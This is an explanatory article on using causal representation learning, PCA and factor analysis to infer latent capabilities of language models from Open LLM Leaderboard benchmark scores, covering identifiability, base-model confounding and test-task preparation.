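# Causal representation learning for discovering latent capabilities of language models

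## Benchmarks, latent capabilities and causal graphs

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover hidden variables, and the causal relations among them, from the measurements they produce. Much of the work uses images, where the measurements are pixels and the hidden variables are facts about the scene, such as the position of a robot's arm. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, treating test scores as the measurements and the capabilities that supposedly produce them as the hidden variables.

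A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can write by repeating the prediction. Developers usually make one in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B, where "8B" means eight billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specialized collection, such as instructions paired with good replies or worked mathematics problems. A great many fine-tuned models can share one base model. Researchers in the field call all the models in a dataset that share a base model a "domain". In the data that Jin and colleagues used, the domain built on Qwen2.5-14B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 332 members.

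To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and record how many it gets right. The score can misrepresent the model's capability. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the questions may have been in the model's training data. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift performance substantially. Someone who wants a model to do their taxes cares whether it can do mathematics, and its score on any one mathematics test is only indirect evidence of that.

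### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Jin and colleagues took their scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, ran the second version from June 2024. According to its launch post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the maintainers dropped every benchmark from the first version because models had reached the human baseline on several of them, some newer models showed signs of having trained on the test material, and other researchers had found errors in the questions. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes the six replacement benchmarks and the scoring rules.

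| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey explicit instructions such as "include keyword x"; the content of the reply does not count | Free text, checked strictly |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Solve varied hard tasks: evaluate logical expressions, detect sarcasm, recognise a shape from drawing code | Multiple choice, 2 to 19 options |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Solve the hardest tier of a set of high-school competition problems | Free text in a prescribed format, exact match |
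| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard for laypeople | Multiple choice, 4 options |
| MUSR | Reason through puzzles of about 1,000 words: murder mysteries, object placement, team allocation | Multiple choice, 2 to 5 options |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions across many fields, in an expert-reviewed and harder version of an older test | Multiple choice, 10 options |

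As the last column shows, only IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 are scored on text that the model writes, and both are strict about its form. A model that gets better at following formatting rules could therefore score higher on MATH Lvl 5 without getting better at mathematics. On GPQA and MUSR, most models scored close to chance at the launch, and when nearly every model is guessing, the scores contain little information about how the models differ.

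Fine-tuning does not raise all six scores together. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and answering everything correctly earns 100, the pretrained version of Llama-3-70B scored 19.67 on GPQA and the instruction-tuned version scored 4.92. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had damaged some expert knowledge. It also noticed that chat versions of some models did much worse than their base models on MATH, apparently because they had become so wordy.

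The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. By then it held results for 4,576 models, from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. According to Kearns, its creators retired it as obsolete because the six benchmarks do not assess the reasoning and agentic abilities (working through a task in many steps, often with tools) in which newer models were improving. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same evaluation procedure on about 2,400 more open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), released up to March 2026.

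### From scores to latent factors

Some of these benchmarks move together. Hugging Face found MMLU-Pro and BBH rather well correlated across models, while IFEval tended to favour models with chat or instruction tuning. One explanation is that a few unobserved capabilities lie behind the six scores, so that two benchmarks correlate when they draw on the same capability. In its simplest form the idea is one equation,

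x = Gz.

Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores, z is a shorter list of latent capability factors, and G, the mixing matrix, contains the weights that turn factors into scores. Jin and colleagues treat the equation as approximate. Psychologists, who have long used such models for human test results, usually add an explicit error term for anything specific to one test, such as confusing wording.

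In an invented example, three tests measure two factors. The first test measures only factor 1, the third measures only factor 2, and the second measures their average. A model with factors z = (60, 40) then has scores x = (60, 50, 40). The unmixing matrix H recovers the factors from the scores, with z = Hx, which is trivial here because the first and third scores are the factors.

It is trivial only because G was known. Suppose an analyst sees only the scores and proposes a different pair of factors, the old factor 1 and the average of the two old factors. The model's values are now 60 and 50. The first test equals the first new factor, the second test equals the second, and the third equals twice the second minus the first, which is 40 again. Every model's scores are exactly the same as before, but the analyst's second "capability" has a different meaning. Any invertible recombination of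 the factors can reproduce the scores in the same way.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, or up to some stated ambiguity. The factors in x = Gz are not identifiable from the scores alone, so testing more models would not help. Narrowing the choice requires an assumption about how the factors behave or a richer kind of data, and causal representation learning uses both.

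### Structural causal models and interventions

The assumption concerns how the factors influence one another, and the standard way to express it is a structural causal model. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines this model as a set of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a separate random term, called the source variable, which represents everything those causes leave unexplained. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. Analysts commonly assume that the graph has no cycles and that the source variables are independent. The independence assumption rules out confounders, meaning common causes omitted from the model.

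A linear example with two capabilities, A and B, in standardised units:

A := ε_A
B := 0.6 A + 0.8 ε_B

Suppose both source variables are independent Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) with mean 0 and variance 1. A language model with ε_A = 1 and ε_B = −0.5 then has A = 1 and B = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left, a direction that an ordinary equation doesn't specify.

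An intervention replaces one of the assignments from outside. If somebody sets A to 2, the second line still operates, so B now averages 1.2. If somebody sets B to 2 instead, A keeps its average of 0 because B does not appear in the first line. But among models that happen to have B = 2 without any intervention, A averages 1.2, because a high B is a sign of a high A. An analyst can use the causal graph to predict how the results of setting a value will differ from those of observing it.

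Now turn the arrow round:

B := ε_B
A := 0.6 B + 0.8 ε_A

In both versions, A and B have variance 1 (0.36 + 0.64 for whichever variable is the effect) and correlation 0.6. Means, variances and correlation fully determine the distribution of two jointly Gaussian variables, so both versions generate data with the same distribution. But intervening to set A to 2 raises the mean of B to 1.2 in the first version and has no effect on B in the second. A third version, in which A and B don't influence each other but an unlisted variable C drives both, can also produce the correlation of 0.6.

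Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that, in general, passive observation cannot separate the three cases without background knowledge or further assumptions. They show why the distinction matters with an example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait reduces the trait, but knocking out the other gene has no effect on it, because that gene only shares a cause with the trait.

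The obvious way to intervene on a language model is to fine-tune it. Jin and colleagues draw an arrow from capability A to capability B to mean that an intervention aimed at A can carry over to B. Their example is a model that improves at mathematics after being fine-tuned on instruction-following data, since a correct solution often depends on keeping to a format and a logical sequence. They treat the base model as a common cause of every capability, which makes it a confounder if one pools all the models. Fine-tuning is less precise than the textbook intervention, which sets a capability to a chosen value and removes the influence of its causes. Fine-tuning only shifts the capability, and it may well shift several others at the same time.

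### When the variables themselves are unobserved

Causal discovery, the inference of a causal graph from data on known variables, is an established field. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) observes that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given. This is reasonable in genetics, where a laboratory can measure the activity of each gene. For language models, we have no direct measurements of a capability such as mathematical reasoning, only benchmark scores that mix it with other things. Causal representation learning therefore has to find the variables as well as the causal relationships between them.

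That makes an already underdetermined problem worse. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state that one cannot learn causal variables and a causal model from purely observational raw data, such as pixels. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that the variables are identifiable given pairs of samples from before and after an intervention, even if which variable it changed is unknown. Jin and colleagues instead rely on differences between domains.

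The method starts from independent component analysis (ICA), a general technique for separating mixed signals. In the usual example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. ICA estimates the weights that undo the mixing, assuming the voices are statistically independent.

ICA needs non-Gaussian sources, and a scatter plot shows why. If two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance are plotted against each other, the cloud of points is round. After any rotation it is still round and its coordinates are still independent, so one cannot tell from the data how far it was rotated. If each source is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and a 45-degree rotation makes it a diamond. The new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because at the diamond's right-hand corner the horizontal coordinate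 is at its maximum and the vertical one must be zero. The coordinates are independent only when the square is upright, and ICA uses this to recover the sources up to their order, sign and scale. It can tolerate one Gaussian source, since the ambiguity arises only when there are at least two.

Non-Gaussian sources also make it possible to tell whether A causes B or B causes A, provided that A and B are observed. If A causes B as in the first pair of equations, ICA recovers A as one source and (B − 0.6A)/0.8 as the other. The formula for the first source does not contain B, so A is the cause.

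That clue disappears once A and B are latent. Write the linear causal model as z = Wz + Dε, where W holds the arrow weights and D the sizes of the source variables. Solving for z and substituting into x = Gz gives

x = G(I − W)⁻¹Dε,

where I is the identity matrix. The scores are a linear mixture of independent sources, as ICA requires, but ICA delivers the product G(I − W)⁻¹D in one piece, with no indication of how to split it. An analyst could take the whole product as the mixing matrix and call the sources themselves the capabilities, with no arrows between them at all, and would fit the data of that domain equally well. So a single domain cannot show that the capabilities have a causal order. Jin and colleagues get round this by assuming that several domains share G and the causal graph while the arrow weights differ. Their algorithm, hierarchical component analysis, searches for one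 G and one order that suit the ICA results of all the domains together.

### Two meanings of "hierarchy"

"Hierarchical" in the algorithm's name refers to an order of influence. A capability comes earlier if changing it changes others, and later if it inherits variation from those before it. The earlier capability need not be the broader one. For example, instruction following could come before mathematical reasoning, even though it is arguably a narrower skill.

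The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence arranges abilities by breadth. Many narrow abilities sit at the bottom, with fewer broad ones, such as fluid reasoning, above them and, in many versions, a single general factor at the top. Lines in a diagram of the theory mean that the narrow abilities under a broad one tend to vary together, which leaves open whether training one would improve another. Ilić and Gignac, whose study Kearns reviews, tried to model leaderboard scores with abilities from this theory but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a model with two factors, one of which is strongly related to scores on every benchmark.

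The two meanings of hierarchy are easy to confuse here because the first factor of Jin and colleagues is also their most general one, and would sit at the top of either diagram. Evidence for one kind of hierarchy need not support the other, since a strong general factor can exist without any causal order among the remaining capabilities, and a causal chain can connect skills of equal breadth.

Jin and colleagues asked whether differences between base models reveal an order of influence among the capabilities behind the leaderboard's scores. For models built on four of those base models, they reported a chain of three factors, in which general problem solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning.

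## Summarising benchmark scores by a few factors

The choice of three factors for that chain came from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the leaderboard. PCA and the related method of factor analysis are the standard ways to summarise many test scores with a few variables. Researchers who have applied them to language models agree that benchmark scores are strongly correlated, but have found anywhere from one to eight factors. Neither method can show which factors influence which others.

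### Principal component analysis step by step

PCA starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst subtracts each column's mean and usually divides by its standard deviation, so that the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores don't dominate. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, until there are as many components as benchmarks. The weights are the eigenvectors of the table's correlation matrix, and the variances of the components are its eigenvalues.

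Suppose two standardised benchmarks correlate at 0.6. The first principal component is their sum divided by √2, and its variance is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The second is their difference divided by √2, with variance 0.4. The total variance is 2, as it is for the original scores, so the first component accounts for 80%. If six benchmarks all correlate at 0.7 with one another, the first component is proportional to their sum and accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.7)/6 = 75% of the variance. Finding a dominant first component therefore adds little to the observation that the benchmarks correlate strongly and positively.

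Jin and colleagues found that the first three principal components account for about 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance in the scores of the leaderboard's 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Three numbers per model are therefore enough to reconstruct its six scores with little loss, and Jin and colleagues take this as support for x = Gz with three factors. But PCA would give the same percentages for any process that produced scores with the same covariances, whether or not the scores came from three capabilities.

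### Where the measurement error goes

Factor analysis adds the test-specific error term that psychologists use:

x = Gz + e.

The entries of e, one per benchmark, are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. Kearns points out that PCA that keeps only the top components amounts to the same equation with e set to zero, so any quirk of a single benchmark has to go into the capability estimates.

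The difference shows up in what the two methods try to reproduce. If the factors have variance 1 and don't correlate, the correlation matrix of the scores is

C = GGᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of error variances. The factors alone have to account for everything off the diagonal, which is to say for the correlations between benchmarks. On the diagonal, each benchmark's variance of 1 divides into a shared part, the sum of its squared loadings (its entries in G), and a part of its own. A common way to estimate the split is principal axis factoring. The analyst guesses the shared parts, puts them on the diagonal of C in place of the 1s, computes G from the leading eigenvectors, gets new shared parts from G, and repeats until the numbers settle.

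Suppose a single capability produces the scores on three tests, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the three pairs. The capability accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance on the three tests, or 65% overall. Factor analysis recovers these figures from the correlations. PCA on the same correlations gives a first component that has loadings of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83 and accounts for 76% of the variance. This percentage is higher because the component includes some of the noise specific to each test, with the largest share coming from the noisiest test.

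Factor analysis can't separate noise from a real skill that only one test measures. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH Lvl 5 is the only mathematics test and IFEval is the only test of instruction following, so anything specific to either skill could end up in e.

Six benchmarks are also too few to test a three-factor model of this kind. Their scores have 21 variances and covariances, and the model has 21 free parameters: 18 loadings and 6 error variances, minus 3 because the factors can be rotated. The model could match almost any leaderboard, so a good fit would not be evidence for it. Because Jin and colleagues leave out the error term e, a large enough quirk of one benchmark can be mistaken for part of a capability.

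### One factor, three or eight

Kearns reviews two early studies that took their methods from psychology. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University, and labelled their factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension was the largest factor, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the models' parameter counts. The fit was poor with so few models. The comparative fit index (CFI), a standard measure, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

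Ilić and Gignac (2024) had far more data. They started with the 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The factor common to all their benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81, and they named it "Artificial General Ability" after the general factor in human intelligence research. Parameter count explained only a quarter of its variance.

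Ruan and colleagues (2024) were after predictions. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it, such as its parameter count or the amount of computation, and developers normally fit one by training a series of models of different sizes. The "observational" scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues use published models instead. Each model has a short vector of capabilities s, and within a family of models s grows with the logarithm of training computation c:

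s ≈ t log c + v.

Each model family has its own vectors t and v, so some families can turn computation into capability more efficiently than others. A benchmark score is approximately σ(β·s + α), where σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and s is the first three principal components of seven benchmark scores. According to Kearns, this method, fitted on weaker models, predicted how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside the original seven more accurately than laws based on computation or parameter count alone.

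In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, with three prompts per task, and extracted eight factors by principal axis factoring. Similar-looking tasks sometimes fell under different factors. TriviaQA and GPQA both test question answering, but TriviaQA was grouped with long-document comprehension and GPQA with graduate-level reasoning. A summarisation task and a mathematics test shared a factor that the researchers call precision and fidelity. The factor names, which did not affect the factors themselves, came from two language models that had read summaries of each factor's main tasks.

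In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used the same method on published results for 156 models and found a single factor. Its loadings ranged from 0.768 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 on GPQA Diamond. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, and give this as a reason to build tests of more basic cognitive abilities.

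| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors or components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34, by Kearns's count | Factor analysis | 3; the largest has 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard, March 2024 | Factor analysis with a structure chosen in advance | 2; the general one has 65.6% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | PCA | 3; the first has about 80% |
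| Jin and colleagues | 4,576 | 6 | PCA | 3; the first has 76% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1, with 75% |

These results conflict less than the factor counts suggest. Factor analysis can find a factor only if several tests share it. A set of 44 tasks that includes summarisation, dialogue, legal documents and ethical judgement can therefore reveal many more factors than a set of ten tests weighted towards hard science, mathematics and coding.

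The choice of models also affects the factors. IFBench, a test of instruction following, has a loading of 0.861 on the single factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues, whereas IFEval tended to vary separately from the other benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. One plausible reason is that the leaderboard mixes raw base models with chat versions, which differ greatly in how well they follow instructions even when their knowledge is similar. Jin and colleagues repeated their PCA within each of eight groups of models, one per base model. They needed two components to explain 95% of the variance for Gemma-2-9B, three for four of the other groups, and four for the remaining three.

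The number of components also depends on the stopping rule. Jin and colleagues marked the point where the cumulative explained variance passes 95%. Maimon and colleagues combined an 85% threshold with a rule that keeps eigenvalues above 1. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than those from random tables of the same size. If the leaderboard's 76%, 15% and 6% came from standardised scores, the eigenvalues would be about 4.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and a researcher who kept only those above 1 would have reported one component instead of three.

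### Kearns's case that the general factor is model size

Kearns thinks that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Psychologists designed factor models for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, a published number that predicts scores on nearly everything. When a collection of models differs so much in size, a method that looks for the largest source of shared variation is likely to find size first, and size is then mistaken for an ability.

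He therefore puts size into the model as a cause of the capabilities, and calls the result the structured capabilities model. For a model with n parameters,

z = w log n + u
y = Gz + e.

The first line is a scaling law for each capability, with w giving the effect of size and u the part of the capability that size doesn't predict. The second line is ordinary factor analysis. (Kearns writes both as one equation, B′ = L[w log n] + E, and leaves u implicit.) The scores y are not raw accuracies b but

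y = β + (1/α) log[(b − c)/(1 − b)],

where c is the score from guessing, β sets the difficulty of the task and α how sharply accuracy rises with ability. Take a task with four options, so c = 0.25, and let α = 1 and β = 0. Accuracies of 0.625, 0.85 and 0.95 become 0, 1.39 and 2.64. The step from 0.85 to 0.95 now counts for nearly as much as the step from 0.625 to 0.85, which makes sense if the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain.

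For data, Kearns went beneath the leaderboard's single BBH score to its separate tasks, and obtained 19 accuracies for each of 4,395 models. Their average rank correlation was 0.64. Size alone explained between 12% of the variance (on Web of lies, a logic puzzle) and 52% (on Ruin names, which involves humorous edits to names). He fitted five factors in four versions of the model, with raw or transformed scores and with or without the size term. For three of them he reports how the shared variance divides among the factors:

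| Scores | Size term | RMSEA (misfit; lower is better) | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The full model, in the last row, fits well by the usual standards, with a CFI of 0.978. Its first factor is associated with simple counting and parsing, and its second with sarcasm, humour and everyday causal judgement. The third is associated with tracking a changing situation over many steps, and is mostly present in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion, and that adding a general ability to the model makes the explanation worse.

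His own results don't quite support that. The dominant factor had already split in the second row, before size entered the model, so the split came from the transformation. Adding size made the absolute fit slightly worse, with the CFI falling from 0.984 to 0.978. It improved the Akaike information criterion, which weighs likelihood against the number of parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743. But the model with the size term has an extra predictor for the same scores, so the improvement shows that size helps to predict them, which was not in dispute.

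Size accounts for only part of the overlap between tasks. When Kearns subtracted the best size-based prediction from the scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The dominant factor in the first row shared only 47% of its variance with size. On the leaderboard, models built on the same base model have nearly the same number of parameters, yet the first component still accounted for between 63% and 91% of the variance within the eight such groups that Jin and colleagues examined. Size can't explain that component, though it may not be the same one as in the full leaderboard, and it may have more to do with instruction tuning than with general ability.

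A factor that correlates with size could still be a capability. If larger models are more capable across the board, a true measure of general capability should correlate with size, and in Kearns's first equation size acts through the capabilities. His warning matters more for causal claims, because size is a possible confounder in any study that pools models of all sizes.

Kearns also tested whether his factors predict better than principal components. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, fitted a regression on the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, in transformed units, was 1.156 for his factors, 1.473 for the PCA method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for size alone.

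Both ways of estimating capabilities clearly beat size alone. The difference between the two is much less certain. Kearns's model did better on 12 of 19 tasks, and his significance test gave p = 0.637. About 70% of the difference in the averages comes from one task, Temporal sequences, where the errors were 5.879 and 10.087. The factors also came from transformed scores and a model with a size term, while the principal components came from raw scores, so an advantage for either method would not show that the error term was responsible.

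### The rotation problem

The swap of factors in the earlier three-test example works in general. Let R be any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as there are factors. Since RR⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

Gz = G(RR⁻¹)z = (GR)(R⁻¹z).

So GR and R⁻¹z predict the same scores as G and z. If the factors must be uncorrelated with variance 1, R must be a rotation or a reflection, so RRᵀ is the identity. The correlations between scores then stay the same too, because (GR)(GR)ᵀ = GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. Adding an error term e doesn't distinguish G from GR, because e is the same for both.

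The dispute over whether there is one factor or several depends partly on this freedom. For example, two mathematics tests and two language tests might have the loadings on the left. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right.

| Test | General factor | Mathematics versus language | Mainly mathematics | Mainly language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
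| Mathematics 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Language 1 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Language 2 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

Both pairs of factors imply a correlation of 0.73 between tests of the same kind and 0.55 between tests of different kinds. In the left pair, a general ability accounts for 88% of the shared variance. The right pair has two equally large abilities and no general one. The percentage for "the largest factor" therefore depends on the analyst's choice of rotation as well as on the data.

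Each method makes the choice by convention. PCA picks the directions of greatest variance. Many factor analysts rotate until each test loads heavily on few factors, because the resulting factors are easier to name. Ilić and Gignac used a theory to fix some loadings at zero in advance. The choice hardly matters for prediction, because if Ruan and colleagues rotated their capability vector s, the coefficients β would change to compensate and every forecast would stay the same. But a developer who wants to know which capability to train needs factors that correspond to something training can change.

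The correlations between factors also don't determine their causal order. An analyst who has settled on three correlated factors can regress the second on the first, and the third on the first two. The residuals at each step are uncorrelated with the earlier factors, so the regressions have the form of a linear causal model in which the first factor influences the second and both influence the third. The analyst can do this with the factors in any of the six possible orders, and each order reproduces the same correlations exactly.

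Fit alone does not determine the factors, and Jin and colleagues object to PCA because it has no causal constraints to narrow the choice. Their own constraint is that the same mixing matrix and causal order must fit several domains. A recombination of the factors that looks like a causal chain among the Llama-3-8B models will generally not look like one, in the same order, among the Qwen2.5-14B models. Unlike the conventions for rotating factors, this constraint can fail, because there may be no matrix and order that fit all the domains.

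## Why the base model has to be controlled for

To apply that constraint, an analyst first has to group the models by base model. A more basic reason to group them is that a strong base model tends to raise the scores of all its descendants on every benchmark, which makes the benchmarks correlate even if no capability influences another.

### A numerical example

According to Jin and colleagues, the base model Llama-3-8B scored 12% on IFEval and 5% on MATH Lvl 5, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 36% and 29%. Suppose four developers fine-tune each of them, and fine-tuning moves each score up or down by 4 points, independently of the other score. The results (invented) would be:

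| Base model | IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 scores of four fine-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | (8, 1), (8, 9), (16, 1), (16, 9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | (32, 25), (32, 33), (40, 25), (40, 33) |

Within each group the two scores have a correlation of 0. For the eight models together,

pooled covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group means.

The first term is 0. The group means lie 12 points on either side of the overall mean on both tests, so the second term is 12 × 12 = 144. Each test has a variance of 144 + 4² = 160, and the pooled correlation is 144/160 = 0.9.

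In this example, a gain in instruction following has no effect on mathematics. But regressing MATH on IFEval across all eight models gives a slope of 0.9, so an analyst might conclude that a 10-point gain in instruction following brings 9 points in mathematics. PCA has the same problem, because the first component of the pooled scores mostly reflects which base model each developer started from. It accounts for 95% of the variance, so it could be mistaken for a general ability.

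Subtracting each group's mean solves the problem, and PCA or ICA within a single domain subtracts it automatically. Holding the base model constant also holds constant everything that happened in pretraining, including the parameter count that Kearns worries about, but not the fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model on instructions and mathematics problems together may raise both scores, and the correlation this creates within a domain is not evidence that one skill helps the other.

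### Working out which base model a model came from

The leaderboard has a "Base model" column, but the model it lists is usually a fine-tuned version of another model. Jin and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm to identify the original base model. It first checks the most reliable clue, which is a base model and size in the model's name, such as "Llama-3.1-8B". If it finds none, it looks for a family and version, such as "llama-3", and uses the parameter count to tell the 8B model from the 70B one.

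As a last resort, the algorithm identifies the base model from architecture and parameter count. Many developers use the Llama architecture without Llama's trained parameters, so the algorithm labels a model Llama-3-8B on this basis only if it has between 7.8 and 8.3 billion parameters. It allows wider ranges for Mistral and Qwen, on the assumption that developers who use those architectures usually start from the trained parameters. If no clue is good enough, it leaves the model out. In all, it matched 3,360 of the 4,576 models, or 73%.

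Some matches may be wrong. A name can mention a base model for another reason, such as that model having generated the training data. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same architecture and the same size, so the last step cannot distinguish them. Jin and colleagues do not report an error rate. Confusing base models this similar probably does little harm, but confusing dissimilar ones can do a lot of harm. If one in 20 models in the example's Llama-3-8B group really came from Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation within that group would rise from 0 to 0.63.

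Even perfect matching would leave some mixing, because many models descend from a base model through an intermediate one. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B average 82% on IFEval and 55% on MATH Lvl 5, far above the base model on both. A domain that includes models derived directly from the base model and models derived through an intermediate one therefore still contains two groups. If the intermediate model's developer trained it on both instructions and mathematics, the misleading correlation from the example reappears within the domain.

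### Comparing the domains

The assumption that the domains share a mixing matrix G has a consequence that one can check. In the earlier example with three tests, where the second measures the average of two factors, every model's scores satisfy

x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0.

This equation describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of scores. The models lie on this plane whatever their factors are and however the factors influence one another, because the plane depends only on G. If the second test drew more heavily on factor 1 for another group of models, that group would lie on a different plane. With six benchmarks and three factors, the plane becomes a three-dimensional subspace of a six-dimensional space, which the first three principal components estimate.

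Jin and colleagues ran a separate PCA on each of the eight largest domains and computed a "cosine distance" between each pair of the resulting subspaces, which is 0 if the two coincide. The subspaces for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B nearly coincide, but those for the other three domains do not.

| | Distance from the five similar domains | From Gemma-2-9B | From Mistral-7B |
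|---|---|---|---|
| The five similar domains | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 to 0.36 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The paper does not give the formula for the distance. If it is one minus the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces, then two subspaces that share two directions and are perpendicular in the third are 0.33 apart. The outlying domains might therefore differ from the main five in little more than one direction. For Gemma-2-9B, noise may largely determine that direction, because the third component accounts for only about 2% of the variance. The distance is thus weak evidence that Gemma-2-9B has a different mixing matrix.

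A base model's family and size don't reliably predict its subspace. In a larger comparison of 20 base models, Llama-3-8B's subspace is at a distance of 0.03 from Llama-2-70B's but 0.22 from Llama-3-70B's. It is 0.01 from Qwen2.5-3B's and 0.32 from Qwen2.5-0.5B's.

Sorting models by size instead of by base model can also hide differences. When Jin and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four groups by parameter count and amount of pretraining data, three of the groups had subspaces within 0.02 of one another. These groups looked alike only because each mixed descendants of different base models. For example, the group with many parameters and little data includes descendants of both Llama-2-70B and a large Mixtral model, and the subspaces of these two domains are 0.35 apart.

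### Training on the test task

When the models are grouped by upload year, their subspaces shift sharply between 2023 and 2024, which are 0.26 apart. The subspaces for 2022 and 2023 are only 0.04 apart, and those for 2024 and 2025 coincide. Jin and colleagues note a similar break in earlier work. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argued that developers began around late 2023 to prepare base models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, for instance by adding instruction data to pretraining. This differs from leaking the test questions, and they consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

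They compared 56 base models by fitting

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point on the log C scale at which models start to beat the chance score r, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Moving the cutoff by two months in either direction made little difference.

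Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and θ fell to roughly zero. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage also disappeared without fine-tuning when the researchers stopped listing the options and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily having more knowledge.

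The evidence is more mixed for the benchmarks Jin and colleagues used. Newer base models outperformed older ones on all five that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried (they left out IFEval). The same fine-tuning removed the gap on GPQA and MUSR and cut it by 40% on BBH, where the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. It cut the gap by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Lvl 5, and both gaps remained significant. The fine-tuning data may have suited these two benchmarks poorly, since most of its questions had four options and those in MMLU-Pro have ten. With MMLU-Pro reduced to four options, the gap remaining after fine-tuning was no longer significant.

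Test preparation could plausibly change a domain's subspace. Fine-tuning can improve an unprepared base model more, because teaching it the multiple-choice format can raise several scores together. This adds a direction of variation among its descendants that those of a well-prepared base model would mostly lack. If preparation raised the scores of all of a base model's descendants equally, the subspace would not change, because PCA subtracts the mean.

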